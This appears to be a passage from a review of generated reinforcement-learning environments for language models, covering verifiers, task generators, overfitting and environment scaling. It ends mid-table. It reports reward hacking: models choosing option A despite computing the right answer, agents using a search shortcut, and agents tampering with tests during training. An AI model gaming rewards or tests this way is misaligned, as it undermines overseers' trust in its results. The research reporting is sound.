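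It may also matter that the method uses regret rather than learnability, the measure that Rutherford and colleagues prefer. If an agent never gets the cheese in levels where it's away from the corner, those levels have zero learnability, so selecting by learnability would skip the levels the agent needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied this.

### The same experiment with a language model

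Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a close equivalent of the CoinRun experiment on language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with reinforcement learning. In one version the correct answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. The two versions were otherwise identical, and the reward was correct on every question, so this is a different problem from a faulty verifier.

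A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the correct answer in varied positions scored about 67% on 135 new questions with shuffled answers. When the correct answer was always A in training, the model chose A 99% of the time on the new questions and scored about 26%, close to chance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell to 31% after the same training, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't predict which models will learn the shortcut of choosing A. Training began with a stage in which models gave only a letter and no reasoning, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

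Some models worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. Much like the CoinRun agent, they kept the skill but did not pursue the intended goal. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a simple check of the final number in the reasoning found this in 19% of answers, while a second language model acting as judge found it in 66%, so the rate is very uncertain.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered fully on maths, but on 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A about 84% of the time.

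## How are procedurally generated tasks built for language models?

Mishra and colleagues trained their models on a fixed list of school maths problems. A generator can supply new problems for as long as training lasts, but someone has to write both the generator and a program that checks the answers. Researchers built the first large collections by hand. By 2026, many were having language models write the tasks instead, sometimes for less than ten cents each. These tasks are often faulty. In one sample of model-written websites, only about half of the tasks could be completed.

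### Template, generator and verifier

Zeng and colleagues write an environment as E = (I, P, R), where I is a prompt template, P is a problem generator and R is a verifier. At difficulty level *d*, the generator draws a random problem *p* from P_d. Filling in the template with *p* gives the prompt I_p, and *p* also determines the verifier R_p.

Their Sudoku environment uses grids made of N-by-M boxes, where neither N nor M can exceed *d* + 2. Level 0 therefore allows grids of up to 4 by 4, and level 1 allows the usual 9 by 9. A small puzzle might go from seed to reward like this:

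1. The generator starts from a solved grid with the rows 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321. It makes random changes that keep the grid valid, and the seed determines which ones. Swapping the top two rows and then exchanging all the 1s and 4s gives 3142, 4231, 2413 and 1324.
2. The generator blanks out some of the cells, leaving 3040, 0201, 2003 and 0320, where 0 means empty.
3. The template turns this into a prompt that shows the grid, explains the rules and asks for four lines of four numbers.
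4. The model replies with a completed grid.
5. The verifier looks for a 4-by-4 grid in the reply. If there isn't one, the reward is −1. A grid that breaks a rule earns 0, and a correct one earns +1. If the model's last row were 4321 instead of 1324, the first column would contain two 4s and the reward would be 0.

A sound verifier must also check that the original numbers are still in place. Otherwise, a model could get full reward on every 4-by-4 puzzle by submitting the same solved grid.

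Some environments give partial credit. In the sorting environment, an answer with *x* of its N numbers in the right place earns (x/N)^10. If the model swaps two numbers in a list of ten, eight are still in place, and the reward is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

The verifier can run code, while the model has to work through the problem in text. Many verifiers therefore solve the problem with a program, such as a known solution to a programming-competition problem.

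For some problems, the verifier doesn't need a solution method. In one environment that asks for an integral, the generator makes up a function, differentiates it, and shows the model only the derivative. The verifier then differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the derivative in the prompt. Differentiation is much more routine than integration, and some functions have no integral that can be written in standard form.

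In another environment, the model must find a route through a set of points joined by one-way links, visiting every point exactly once. The generator first chooses a random route, then adds extra links to disguise it. The verifier only has to follow the model's route and confirm that each link exists.

No known method finds such routes quickly in every large network, but nobody has proved that none exists. For small problems, solving is not much harder than checking. At level 0 the network has just three points, and an ordinary computer can solve a 9-by-9 Sudoku almost instantly. A route is easy to check, but there is no known quick way to check a claim that a network has no such route. The generator avoids this difficulty by building every network around a route.

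### Generators written by hand

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of more than 100 generators and verifiers for subjects such as algebra, geometry, logic and games. Researchers can change how hard the problems are, for example by using longer words or larger graphs. Other settings change a problem's structure, or only its presentation, such as the names of variables. Models from 2025 were usually less accurate on the hard settings than on the easy ones, so the difficulty settings seem to work.

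Generated problems can repeat when a generator's settings allow few different problems. A generator that adds two single-digit numbers has only 100 possible problems, and the generator for RandomMazes has few possible 3-by-3 mazes. The argument that models can't memorise the problems because no two are identical therefore can't hold for every setting. Large problems are much less likely to repeat.

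Zeng and colleagues built RLVE-Gym, a collection of 400 environments, using ideas from programming competitions, mathematics, optimisation, standard algorithms and logic puzzles. The tasks are meant to give the model practice in reasoning, although computers can already do most of them. Each environment's levels are designed so that anyone who can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. For instance, a model that can sort eleven numbers can sort ten. This lets the training program raise the difficulty as the model improves. Training on more of the environments led to better results on held-out ones.

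Zeng and colleagues describe their approach as far cheaper than building DeepMath-103K, a fixed set of about 103,000 maths problems that took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. They call the researchers' labour substantial but do not include its cost in the comparison.

### A fictional world built from rules

Hand-written rules can also generate a world for a model to search. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 fictional people in 100 family trees, linked by family ties and friendships. A template turns each person's record into a short encyclopedia-style article. The model has to search these articles to answer questions that involve up to seven links, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?"

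A set of grammar rules generates each question together with a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language. Running the query on the world's records gives every correct answer. This produced about 55,000 training questions without a language model, and generating more takes almost no compute. A new seed gives a new population, so researchers can test a model in a world it has never searched. Models trained in the fictional world also got better at searching real Wikipedia articles.

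Some questions had correct answers but were still poor for training. Kabra and colleagues removed all the "how many" questions because models could easily earn reward on them without doing the search. They also found that the original generator too often chose people with few connections as answers, so they changed how it selected answers.

A third problem appeared when they added conditions to the questions, as in "the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice". Models stopped breaking questions into steps and learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare hobby or job often brought up the right article. This hurt their performance on real searches. As in CoinRun, the reward was correct on every training case, but models could earn it with a shortcut instead of the intended skill.

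### Tasks written by a language model

Rules work well for puzzles and family trees, but it is harder to write rules for the variety of jobs people do on computers. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, had a language model write tasks for an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. Their process has four stages:

1. **Description.** The program randomly picks a type of task, a level of complexity and a scenario, such as an engineer searching through log files. From these, the model writes an instruction and a hidden note with the exact files and results that the tests will need.
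2. **Starting state.** The model writes the set-up for a container, an isolated virtual computer, and tests that confirm the required files and programs are there. If the tests fail, the model sees the errors and tries again, up to three times. The program discards tasks that still don't work.
3. **Final tests.** The model writes tests for the finished task. These must fail in the starting state, since otherwise an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing.
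4. **Trial solutions.** OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times. The program keeps the task if at least one attempt passes.

The fourth stage removed about half of the candidates, including many impossible tasks but also some that were just difficult, and left 3,255. If o3 had a 5% chance of solving a valid task on each independent attempt, it would fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the collection to tasks within o3's ability. A pass also shows only that o3 satisfied the tests, which could be wrong. The tasks are also neater than real requests, which are often vague and depend on unstated context.

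| | Reasoning Gym | RLVE-Gym | PhantomEnvironments | Endless Terminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tasks | people, as generators | people, as generators | people, as rules for a world | a language model |
| Size | over 100 generators | 400 generators | about 55,000 training questions | 3,255 tasks |
| What one more task requires | running a program | running a program | running a program | new model calls, a new container and 16 trial solutions |
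| How answers are checked | a verifier for each generator | a verifier for each generator | comparison with Prolog's answers | tests written for each task |

### Ambiguous, impossible and repeated tasks

Zeng and colleagues also tried having leading language models build environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. The models had trouble writing unambiguous prompts, generators that efficiently produced valid and varied problems, and verifiers that could handle the many forms an answer might take. They often missed chances to make a problem easier to check than to solve. Zeng and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and give no failure rates, but later studies have measured some of the same problems.

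Impossible tasks can be very common. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 model-written websites with 6,842 tasks, such as placing an order. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. Broken links and invalid or placeholder content were the most common defects. Missing buttons and steps were rarer but more likely to make a task impossible. An agent that fails an impossible task gets the same reward as one that makes a mistake on a feasible task, so the failure teaches it nothing useful.

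After automatic checks and repairs, 94.8% of the tasks were feasible. The repair program keeps working on a site until it finds a way to complete each task or gives up, so this figure mainly measures how often the repairs succeeded.

There is much less evidence about ambiguous prompts and near-duplicates. An ambiguous prompt often shows up as a verifier problem, when a test requires something the instruction never mentioned. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a system that forbids such hidden requirements and checks new tasks for overlap. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that methods for checking correctness are well established, while diversity, complexity and realism have received too little study. A simple text comparison could miss near-duplicates, because two tasks with different names and files may still require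 exactly the same commands.

### How often are model-written verifiers wrong?

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. It gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as fixing software or handling a bank customer's request, and asked them to write a verifier for each. It ran these verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions, which included unusual but correct ones, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to cheat.

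The main score is

(% of correct solutions accepted) + (% of wrong solutions rejected) − 100,

so a verifier that accepts everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. With the same supporting software for every model, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra did best, at 62.1. Its verifiers accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones. Across all 19 models, acceptance of correct solutions ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and rejection of wrong ones from 79.2% to 96.3%. More reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-6-astra's overall score.

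Wrong solutions can still make up a large share of the rewarded ones. Suppose a model gets a task right on 10 of 100 attempts. A verifier with GPT-6-astra's average error rates would accept about 7 of the 10 correct solutions and 5 of the 90 wrong ones, so around 40% of the rewards would go to wrong solutions. The true share would depend on the kinds of mistake the model makes, because the benchmark deliberately includes near misses and attacks.

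In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, roughly nine in ten wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. One verifier for a credit-card task rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted operations omitted a harmless lookup. The model had tested its verifier on a solution of its own, but that solution didn't use the lookup either, and it still never passed.

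*Envs-FORGE* admits a task to training only if the task's own reference solution earns full reward, a check that would expose a verifier that rejects everything. A verifier could still pass this check and reject other correct solutions, so Yin and colleagues recommend also testing other solutions the task permits.

Verifiers in established benchmarks can also be faulty. Before testing the models, Yin and colleagues checked 267 existing tasks and excluded 45 because their verifiers had confirmed defects. In 35 of the 45, all from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

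### Have newer systems solved these problems?

Several 2026 systems have a language model write a reusable generator, a task Zeng and colleagues found difficult. In *ReSyn* (2026), the model writes one program containing both the problem generator and the verifier. Once checked, that program can produce any number of problems.

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents. It compares an agent's successes and failures to find a skill the agent lacks, such as looking up the right customer record. A language model then writes an environment to practise that skill. Each seed creates new customers, database records and a correct solution, and the verifier compares the agent's final database with the one that solution would produce. Training on these environments raised one model's pass rate on a customer-service benchmark by 15.3 points. The environments were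 therefore good enough to be useful, but the gain doesn't measure how many contained errors.

Another approach is to start from something already known to be solvable. *AutoGym* (2026) criticises earlier systems for writing a task before establishing that the environment contains a valid solution that a program can check. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) starts from mechanisms whose answers a program can compute, then builds varied tasks around them. The Sudoku generator similarly starts from a completed grid.

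Some systems use both code and a language model to judge whether an agent has completed a task. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an agent that creates a duplicate calendar event and adds a session to the wrong one. Every command succeeds, so a model that reads only the agent's actions might count the task as done, while code that checks the database shows that the intended event hasn't changed. But code alone can be too rigid, for example when a tool fails temporarily.

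Some tasks, such as web design, have no clear right answer. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies RLVE's template, generator and verifier to web design without assuming that one verifier can measure good design. The system compares its standards with experts' judgements and sets aside environments where the judge's rewards drift from a separate control measure.

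Generating tasks has become cheap. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports making 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, about eight cents each, where people would need hours per task. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes 5,018 environments that remained after automatic correction and filtering. Models can now do much of the work that Zeng and colleagues did by hand, but the results still need extensive checks. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that model-written verifiers remain a particular weakness.

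### Use in practice, and long lists of fixed tasks

Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools and computing power for training models, is unusually open about the environments it uses. It runs a public platform called the Environments Hub, and *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reports that the company gathered more than 400 environments and evaluations in two months, partly by paying contributors. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes a 106-billion-parameter model that the company trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and released along with a wide collection of environments from the platform. This is good evidence that developers train sizeable models on such collections, but it doesn't show how much other companies rely on generated tasks.

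Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced "365,000+ environments" in July 2026. These are individual tasks from 23 existing collections: about 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in web and literature search, and 28,600 in terminal use. Each task is typically one bug to fix or one question to answer, so it corresponds to a level in CoinRun rather than a whole game.

A generator produces a new task and a matching check from each new seed, whereas a fixed list grows only when someone adds to it. A researcher can choose harder tasks from a fixed list but can't make a given task slightly harder. This distinction doesn't depend on who wrote the tasks. TRACE's model-written programs are generators, while the 3,255 tasks from Endless Terminals are a fixed list, although the process that produced them can be run again to write more. Some of the lists that Prime Intellect collected also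 came from programs, including one that inserts bugs into working software. Fixed lists can be more realistic, since many of the software tasks come from real bugs and their fixes.

Prime Intellect checked several of the software collections in two ways. The tests had to fail before any change to the code and pass after the known fix, with repeated runs to catch unreliable tests. The number of tasks that survived varied enormously:

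| Collection | Original tasks | Tasks kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |

These rates may overstate how many tasks were broken. In SWE-rebench-V2, for example, Prime Intellect removed all tasks in programming languages whose set-ups were broken, and some of those tasks may have worked.

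The checks also miss tests that are too narrow. A test based on the original fix may require a particular error message or internal function name, and so reject a different fix that works equally well. The original fix always passes its own tests, so running it can't reveal this problem.

Agents can also earn rewards by tampering with the tests, which Prime Intellect has seen in its own training runs. Two of the original collections left test files where an agent could read them. The company now hides these files until the agent has finished, but the tests still run on the same virtual computer the agent used. The company plans to move them to a separate one.

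## Do language models overfit to a small set of training tasks?

In 2025, researchers found that a small language model could improve about as much from training on one maths problem as from training on 1,209. Most of the improvement seems to come from abilities the model had before reinforcement learning began. A generator's unlimited supply of new problems may therefore matter less for language models than for game agents, which memorise small training sets. Language models still overfit, for example to benchmark problems in their pretraining text or to a small training set after too much training.

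### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Training it on a single geometry problem raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six maths benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%. The researchers chose the best checkpoint for both training sets using the same six benchmarks, so the scores after training are all slightly inflated. In CoinRun, by contrast, going from 100 levels to 4,000 raised the score on new levels by almost 30 points.

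Another problem, which asks for the wind's speed given its pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well. The model had little to learn from this problem. Before training, it usually set up the equation correctly, and 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, although the answer key gave 12.8.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. At each step the model wrote 1,024 solutions to the problem, in groups of eight, and GRPO compared each solution's reward *r_i* with the others in its group:

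A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes solutions with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If all eight solutions are correct, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The model's average benchmark score kept rising after the model was solving its one problem almost every time, when learning should have stopped. It reached that point before step 100, but the score rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues credit an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output and so causes occasional mistakes. When one solution in a group of eight is wrong, GRPO penalises it seven times as strongly as it favours each correct one. Without the bonus, scores improved little after step 150.

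The model did eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million attempts, it began to mix correct working with unintelligible text in several languages. The same happened after about 1,800 steps on the geometry problem. Yet its solutions to test problems stayed readable, and the model trained on the sail problem scored 74% on MATH-500 at step 1,860.

### Answer format and existing ability

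Much of the gain came from learning to finish an answer properly. The checker looks for a final answer inside a box, which is a piece of mathematical markup. The untrained model produced a box in only 60% of its MATH-500 solutions, partly because around 40% of them ended in endless repetition. These are the figures during training on the sail problem:

| Training step | Solutions with a boxed answer | MATH-500 score |
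|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

About 34 of the 38 points came in the first 60 steps, as the model began boxing almost all its answers. The last four came after the share of boxed answers had stopped rising, so formatting can't explain them. A second language model judged whether each solution contained the right answer anywhere, boxed or not. It also scored the untrained model at about 36%, so that model wasn't simply leaving the box off correct answers.

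Wang and colleagues then rewarded the model for any answer the checker could read, whether right or wrong. Training on the sail problem this way raised the six-benchmark average to 29.2%, compared with 35.0% when only correct answers earned a reward. Learning the format could therefore account for about two thirds of the gain.

The rest could be ability from pretraining that the model wasn't using. The strongest evidence for this comes from prompting without training. When the researchers put the sail problem and a model-written solution into the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after training on one problem. A single worked example can't teach a model competition mathematics, so the model must already have had most of this ability. The choice of example matters, since the average was 21.7% with four standard examples from the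 model's developer.

Correct rewards still made a difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 73.4% on MATH-500 when the answer key was changed to 12.7, but only 57.0% when the key was 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave. It reached 64.4% with a key so far off that the model never guessed it, about the same as with the entropy bonus and no reward.

### Random rewards and leaked test problems

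If training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, even a meaningless reward might bring them out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent set of competition problems.

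Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B, but no memorisation effect in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2.

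Wu and colleagues then wrote a generator that builds arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, so the problems could not have leaked. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The researchers conclude that leaked problems are the main reason random rewards seemed to work.

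However, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on generated problems. They used OLMo-2, whose developers released copies from many points in its pretraining. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Some runs with random rewards improved a great deal when they started from copies made after the developers had begun adding carefully chosen, task-focused text.

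In one experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the problem with random tokens. The best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never went above 23%. So a model can improve at mathematics without a problem to solve or a meaningful reward, if the prompt elicits the right kind of behaviour.

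The best run exaggerates the effect. In a related experiment with 16 runs per condition, the largest average gain was 13.7 points, although one run reached 80%. Random rewards reinforce arbitrary habits, which happen to be useful in a few runs. Picking the best run by its test score requires the correct answers, which the training didn't use.

Another explanation is the clipping rule that GRPO shares with PPO. If the rule stops an update from raising an action's probability by more than a fifth, an action with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, while one at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random updates might therefore favour what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, and compares this to methods that improve reasoning by making a model more certain. Yet Wang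 and colleagues got an early improvement by making output more varied. Since opposite changes can both help, part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning.

Leaks probably don't explain all of the one-problem result either. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in Minerva Math, a set of university science questions, and it could complete only 0.4% of them. Training on one problem still raised its score there from 11.0% to 27.9%, and putting the worked example in the prompt raised it to 30.1%. But a word-for-word test can miss a paraphrased leak. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines Minerva Math for contamination because random or incorrect rewards changed scores on it so sharply. On AIME 2025, which shows less sign of leakage, one-problem training added only 4 points, or about one question out of 30.

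### Where language models do overfit

Memorising MATH-500 is a form of overfitting, though it happens in pretraining. An older test, the 2024 benchmark GSM-Symbolic, turned grade-school maths problems into templates to vary their wording and numbers. Models of that time scored lower when only the numbers changed.

Models can also depend on the layout of a prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the questions came in the official chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. The base models had not trained on that template. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only raised its score to what it had achieved without the template before this training. A reader could easily mistake the correction of this weakness for new mathematical skill.

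Further training on a small fixed set can also stop helping. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on all 1,209 problems, its benchmark scores stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, or roughly a hundred passes through the set, and then began to fall. Meanwhile, the model was still getting better at the training problems. This pattern is typical of overfitting, and it didn't appear when they trained the same model on one problem.

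*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports similar signs in Dafny, a programming language with a checker that can prove code correct. A model made 13 passes through a fixed set of tasks. Its average reward on held-out tasks stayed below its training reward, and it showed signs of over-optimisation late in training. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run, with no comparison to a larger set of tasks.

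Performance also falls on harder problems, but this can happen without overfitting. In tests by Stojanovski and colleagues, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 72% on code tasks and 34% on graph problems between easy and hard settings. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 62% and 30%. The researchers suggest that models may be applying solution templates instead of robust strategies. But a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would solve 60% of ten-step problems and 36% of twenty-step ones, without having memorised anything. The study also tested models that had already been trained, so its results don't establish whether the hard problems were more difficult than those in the models' training.

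### Varied solutions before reinforcement learning

A better test controls the difficulty at each stage of training. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) does this with RLVE's generated problems. Developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning, before they use reinforcement learning. The researchers tested whether worked solutions that use different kinds of reasoning help.

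They wrote a program that labels each step of a solution, for example as a calculation, a check or a new branch, and summarises how the steps follow one another. From one pool of solutions, they selected 50,000 whose step patterns varied widely and 50,000 whose patterns were close to the average. They trained one copy of OLMo3-7B on each set, with both sets covering problems of difficulty 1 to 5. They then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning on difficulties 1 to 10 and tested them on difficulties 1 to 15.

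The copy trained on varied solutions did better in every difficulty band, including 11 to 15. Of 5,682 test problems, it alone solved 1,133, and the other copy alone solved 53. In the 321 test environments that had supplied no worked solutions, its success rate within eight attempts was 16.9 points higher. Both copies had practised in these environments during reinforcement learning, so the environments were not fully held out.

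Zhang and colleagues think that varied solutions give reinforcement learning more to work with. GRPO learns from a problem only if some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. If each of *G* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that two attempts give a mixed group, with one success and one failure, is 2p(1 − p). This is twice the learnability score used to select game levels. Two models that both average 50% can get very different numbers of mixed groups. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest gets none. If a model instead solves every problem half the time, over 99% of its groups of eight attempts are mixed.

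The researchers measured this just before reinforcement learning, using two other OLMo3-7B copies and 64 maths problems. The copy trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for the other, even though its average accuracy was slightly lower. This fits the explanation, but the difference is only five problems.

The large gains also come from a comparison with deliberately similar solutions, which few developers would choose. When Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random selection and several other methods on three public collections, the average score rose by a relative 1.2% to 10.8%. The two sets of solutions can also cover different problems, so some of the benefit may come from more varied problems. Each condition had a single training run.

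### Why Procgen's level counts don't carry over

The several thousand levels that a CoinRun agent needs are a measure of how hard the game is for its network to learn from scratch. A pretrained language model may need only a reminder. The number of problems it needs depends largely on what it could do beforehand, as Wang and colleagues' results for different models show. The table gives average scores on the six maths benchmarks:

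| Model | Untrained | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | not reported | 19.8 |

The mathematics model gets almost the full benefit from four problems, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B needs about 16. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, keeps improving as the number of problems increases. With only one problem, its performance began to fall after about 100 steps. Llama gains little from any number of problems, and in nearly all of its runs performance began to fall before step 200.

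A model's starting score doesn't predict how much training will help it. Mao and colleagues took two versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in how much pretraining they had received. Both solved 3.5% of a set of generated arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%.

The number of training problems also doesn't capture all the variety in training. A model can write thousands of different solutions to one problem, and it may learn something from each until they all start to succeed. The variety of the solutions it imitates before reinforcement learning matters too. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, taking these solutions from twelve models instead of one raised the share of new puzzles that Qwen3-4B solved within 64 attempts by about 18 percentage points. Drawing the worked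 problems from 399 environments instead of 16 raised it by at most 6.4 points.

Most of these training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained only on mathematics, which is plentiful in pretraining text. An agent learning to use an unfamiliar company's software may be more like a CoinRun agent, with much less existing ability to draw on. To find out how many training tasks it needs, researchers would have to repeat the CoinRun experiment with that model and kind of task, using training sets of different sizes and newly generated tests.

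## Does training on more environments help language models in unseen ones?

A language model can get most of the benefit of a maths training set from a few of its problems, but researchers tested this almost entirely on maths. To help models with other kinds of task, they have tried environment scaling, which means training on more distinct environments instead of more problems from each. This has worked well with puzzles that share a question-and-answer format. Agents that face unfamiliar commands and rules have gained much less from training in other environments, and some have got worse.

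### From one generator to 256

Zeng and colleagues randomly set aside 50 of their 400 puzzle generators and drew 50 problems from each for a test of 2,500 problems. They picked 256 of the other generators for training, and from these they formed smaller sets of 1, 4 and 16. The smallest set contained only multiplication. The set of 4 added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network.

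They trained four models on each set with the same settings. Three of the models had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason step by step, and the fourth was a 7-billion-parameter base model. For all four, larger sets led to better scores on the 50 held-out generators. They report these scores only in a plot, so it is hard to say how much each increase in the number of generators improved them.

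This design separates the effect of the number of environments from that of the amount of data. Each training step used 128 problems, regardless of the set, and even the multiplication generator, the only one in the smallest set, never ran out of new problems. Over 400 steps, for example, a model would train on 51,200 problems. With the smallest set, all of these would be multiplication, and with the largest, each generator would supply about 200. The models trained on 256 generators got far fewer problems from each one but still did better on unfamiliar puzzles.

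Zeng and colleagues tried only one series of sets, starting with arithmetic. A different set of 16 generators might have given better or worse results, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of having more generators from the benefit of having particular ones.

The training and test generators also come from the same collection, and some are closely related. For example, the test includes CountdownClose, and the set of 256 includes CountdownEqual. Another test problem is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and the set of 256 has several other spanning-tree problems. The set of 16 has none of these related problems. Part of the improvement may therefore come from practising puzzles similar to those in the test, since a larger training set is more likely to include them.

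### Results on maths, code and logic benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues also trained models on all 400 generators and tested them on six existing benchmarks, four in maths, one in programming and one in logical reasoning. They started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, whose developers had already trained it for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, until it had nearly stopped improving. Training it for another 1,100 GPU-hours on the generators raised its average score by 3.37 points. Training it instead for another 3,600 GPU-hours on the original problems raised the score by only 0.49 points.

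That comparison favours the generators, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the old problems, so any new training material might have helped. A second, fairer experiment started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned to imitate worked solutions but had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. The researchers trained one copy on the generators and another on DeepMath-103K, the expensive collection of maths problems, for the same number of steps. The copy trained on the generators scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better in programming, logic and two of the maths benchmarks, and about as well on the other two.

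So practice on puzzles such as sorting and Sudoku can improve a model's results on quite different problems. But neither experiment varied the number of generators, so they don't show whether training on 400 improves those results more than training on 16. Both also used small models with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may already have the reasoning skills that small models learn from these puzzles.

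### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Puzzle generators differ in content, but the model always reads a prompt and writes an answer. Xi and colleagues studied agents that act over many steps, in five environments with different commands and feedback. The agent shops online in WebShop, answers questions using a search engine in SearchQA, makes items from the game Minecraft in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves around a grid in BabyAI. WebShop has two commands, search and click, while ALFWorld has 13, such as "open", "heat" and "slice".

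The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each of the five environments and tested every copy in all of them. The table shows average scores over eight attempts at each task.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
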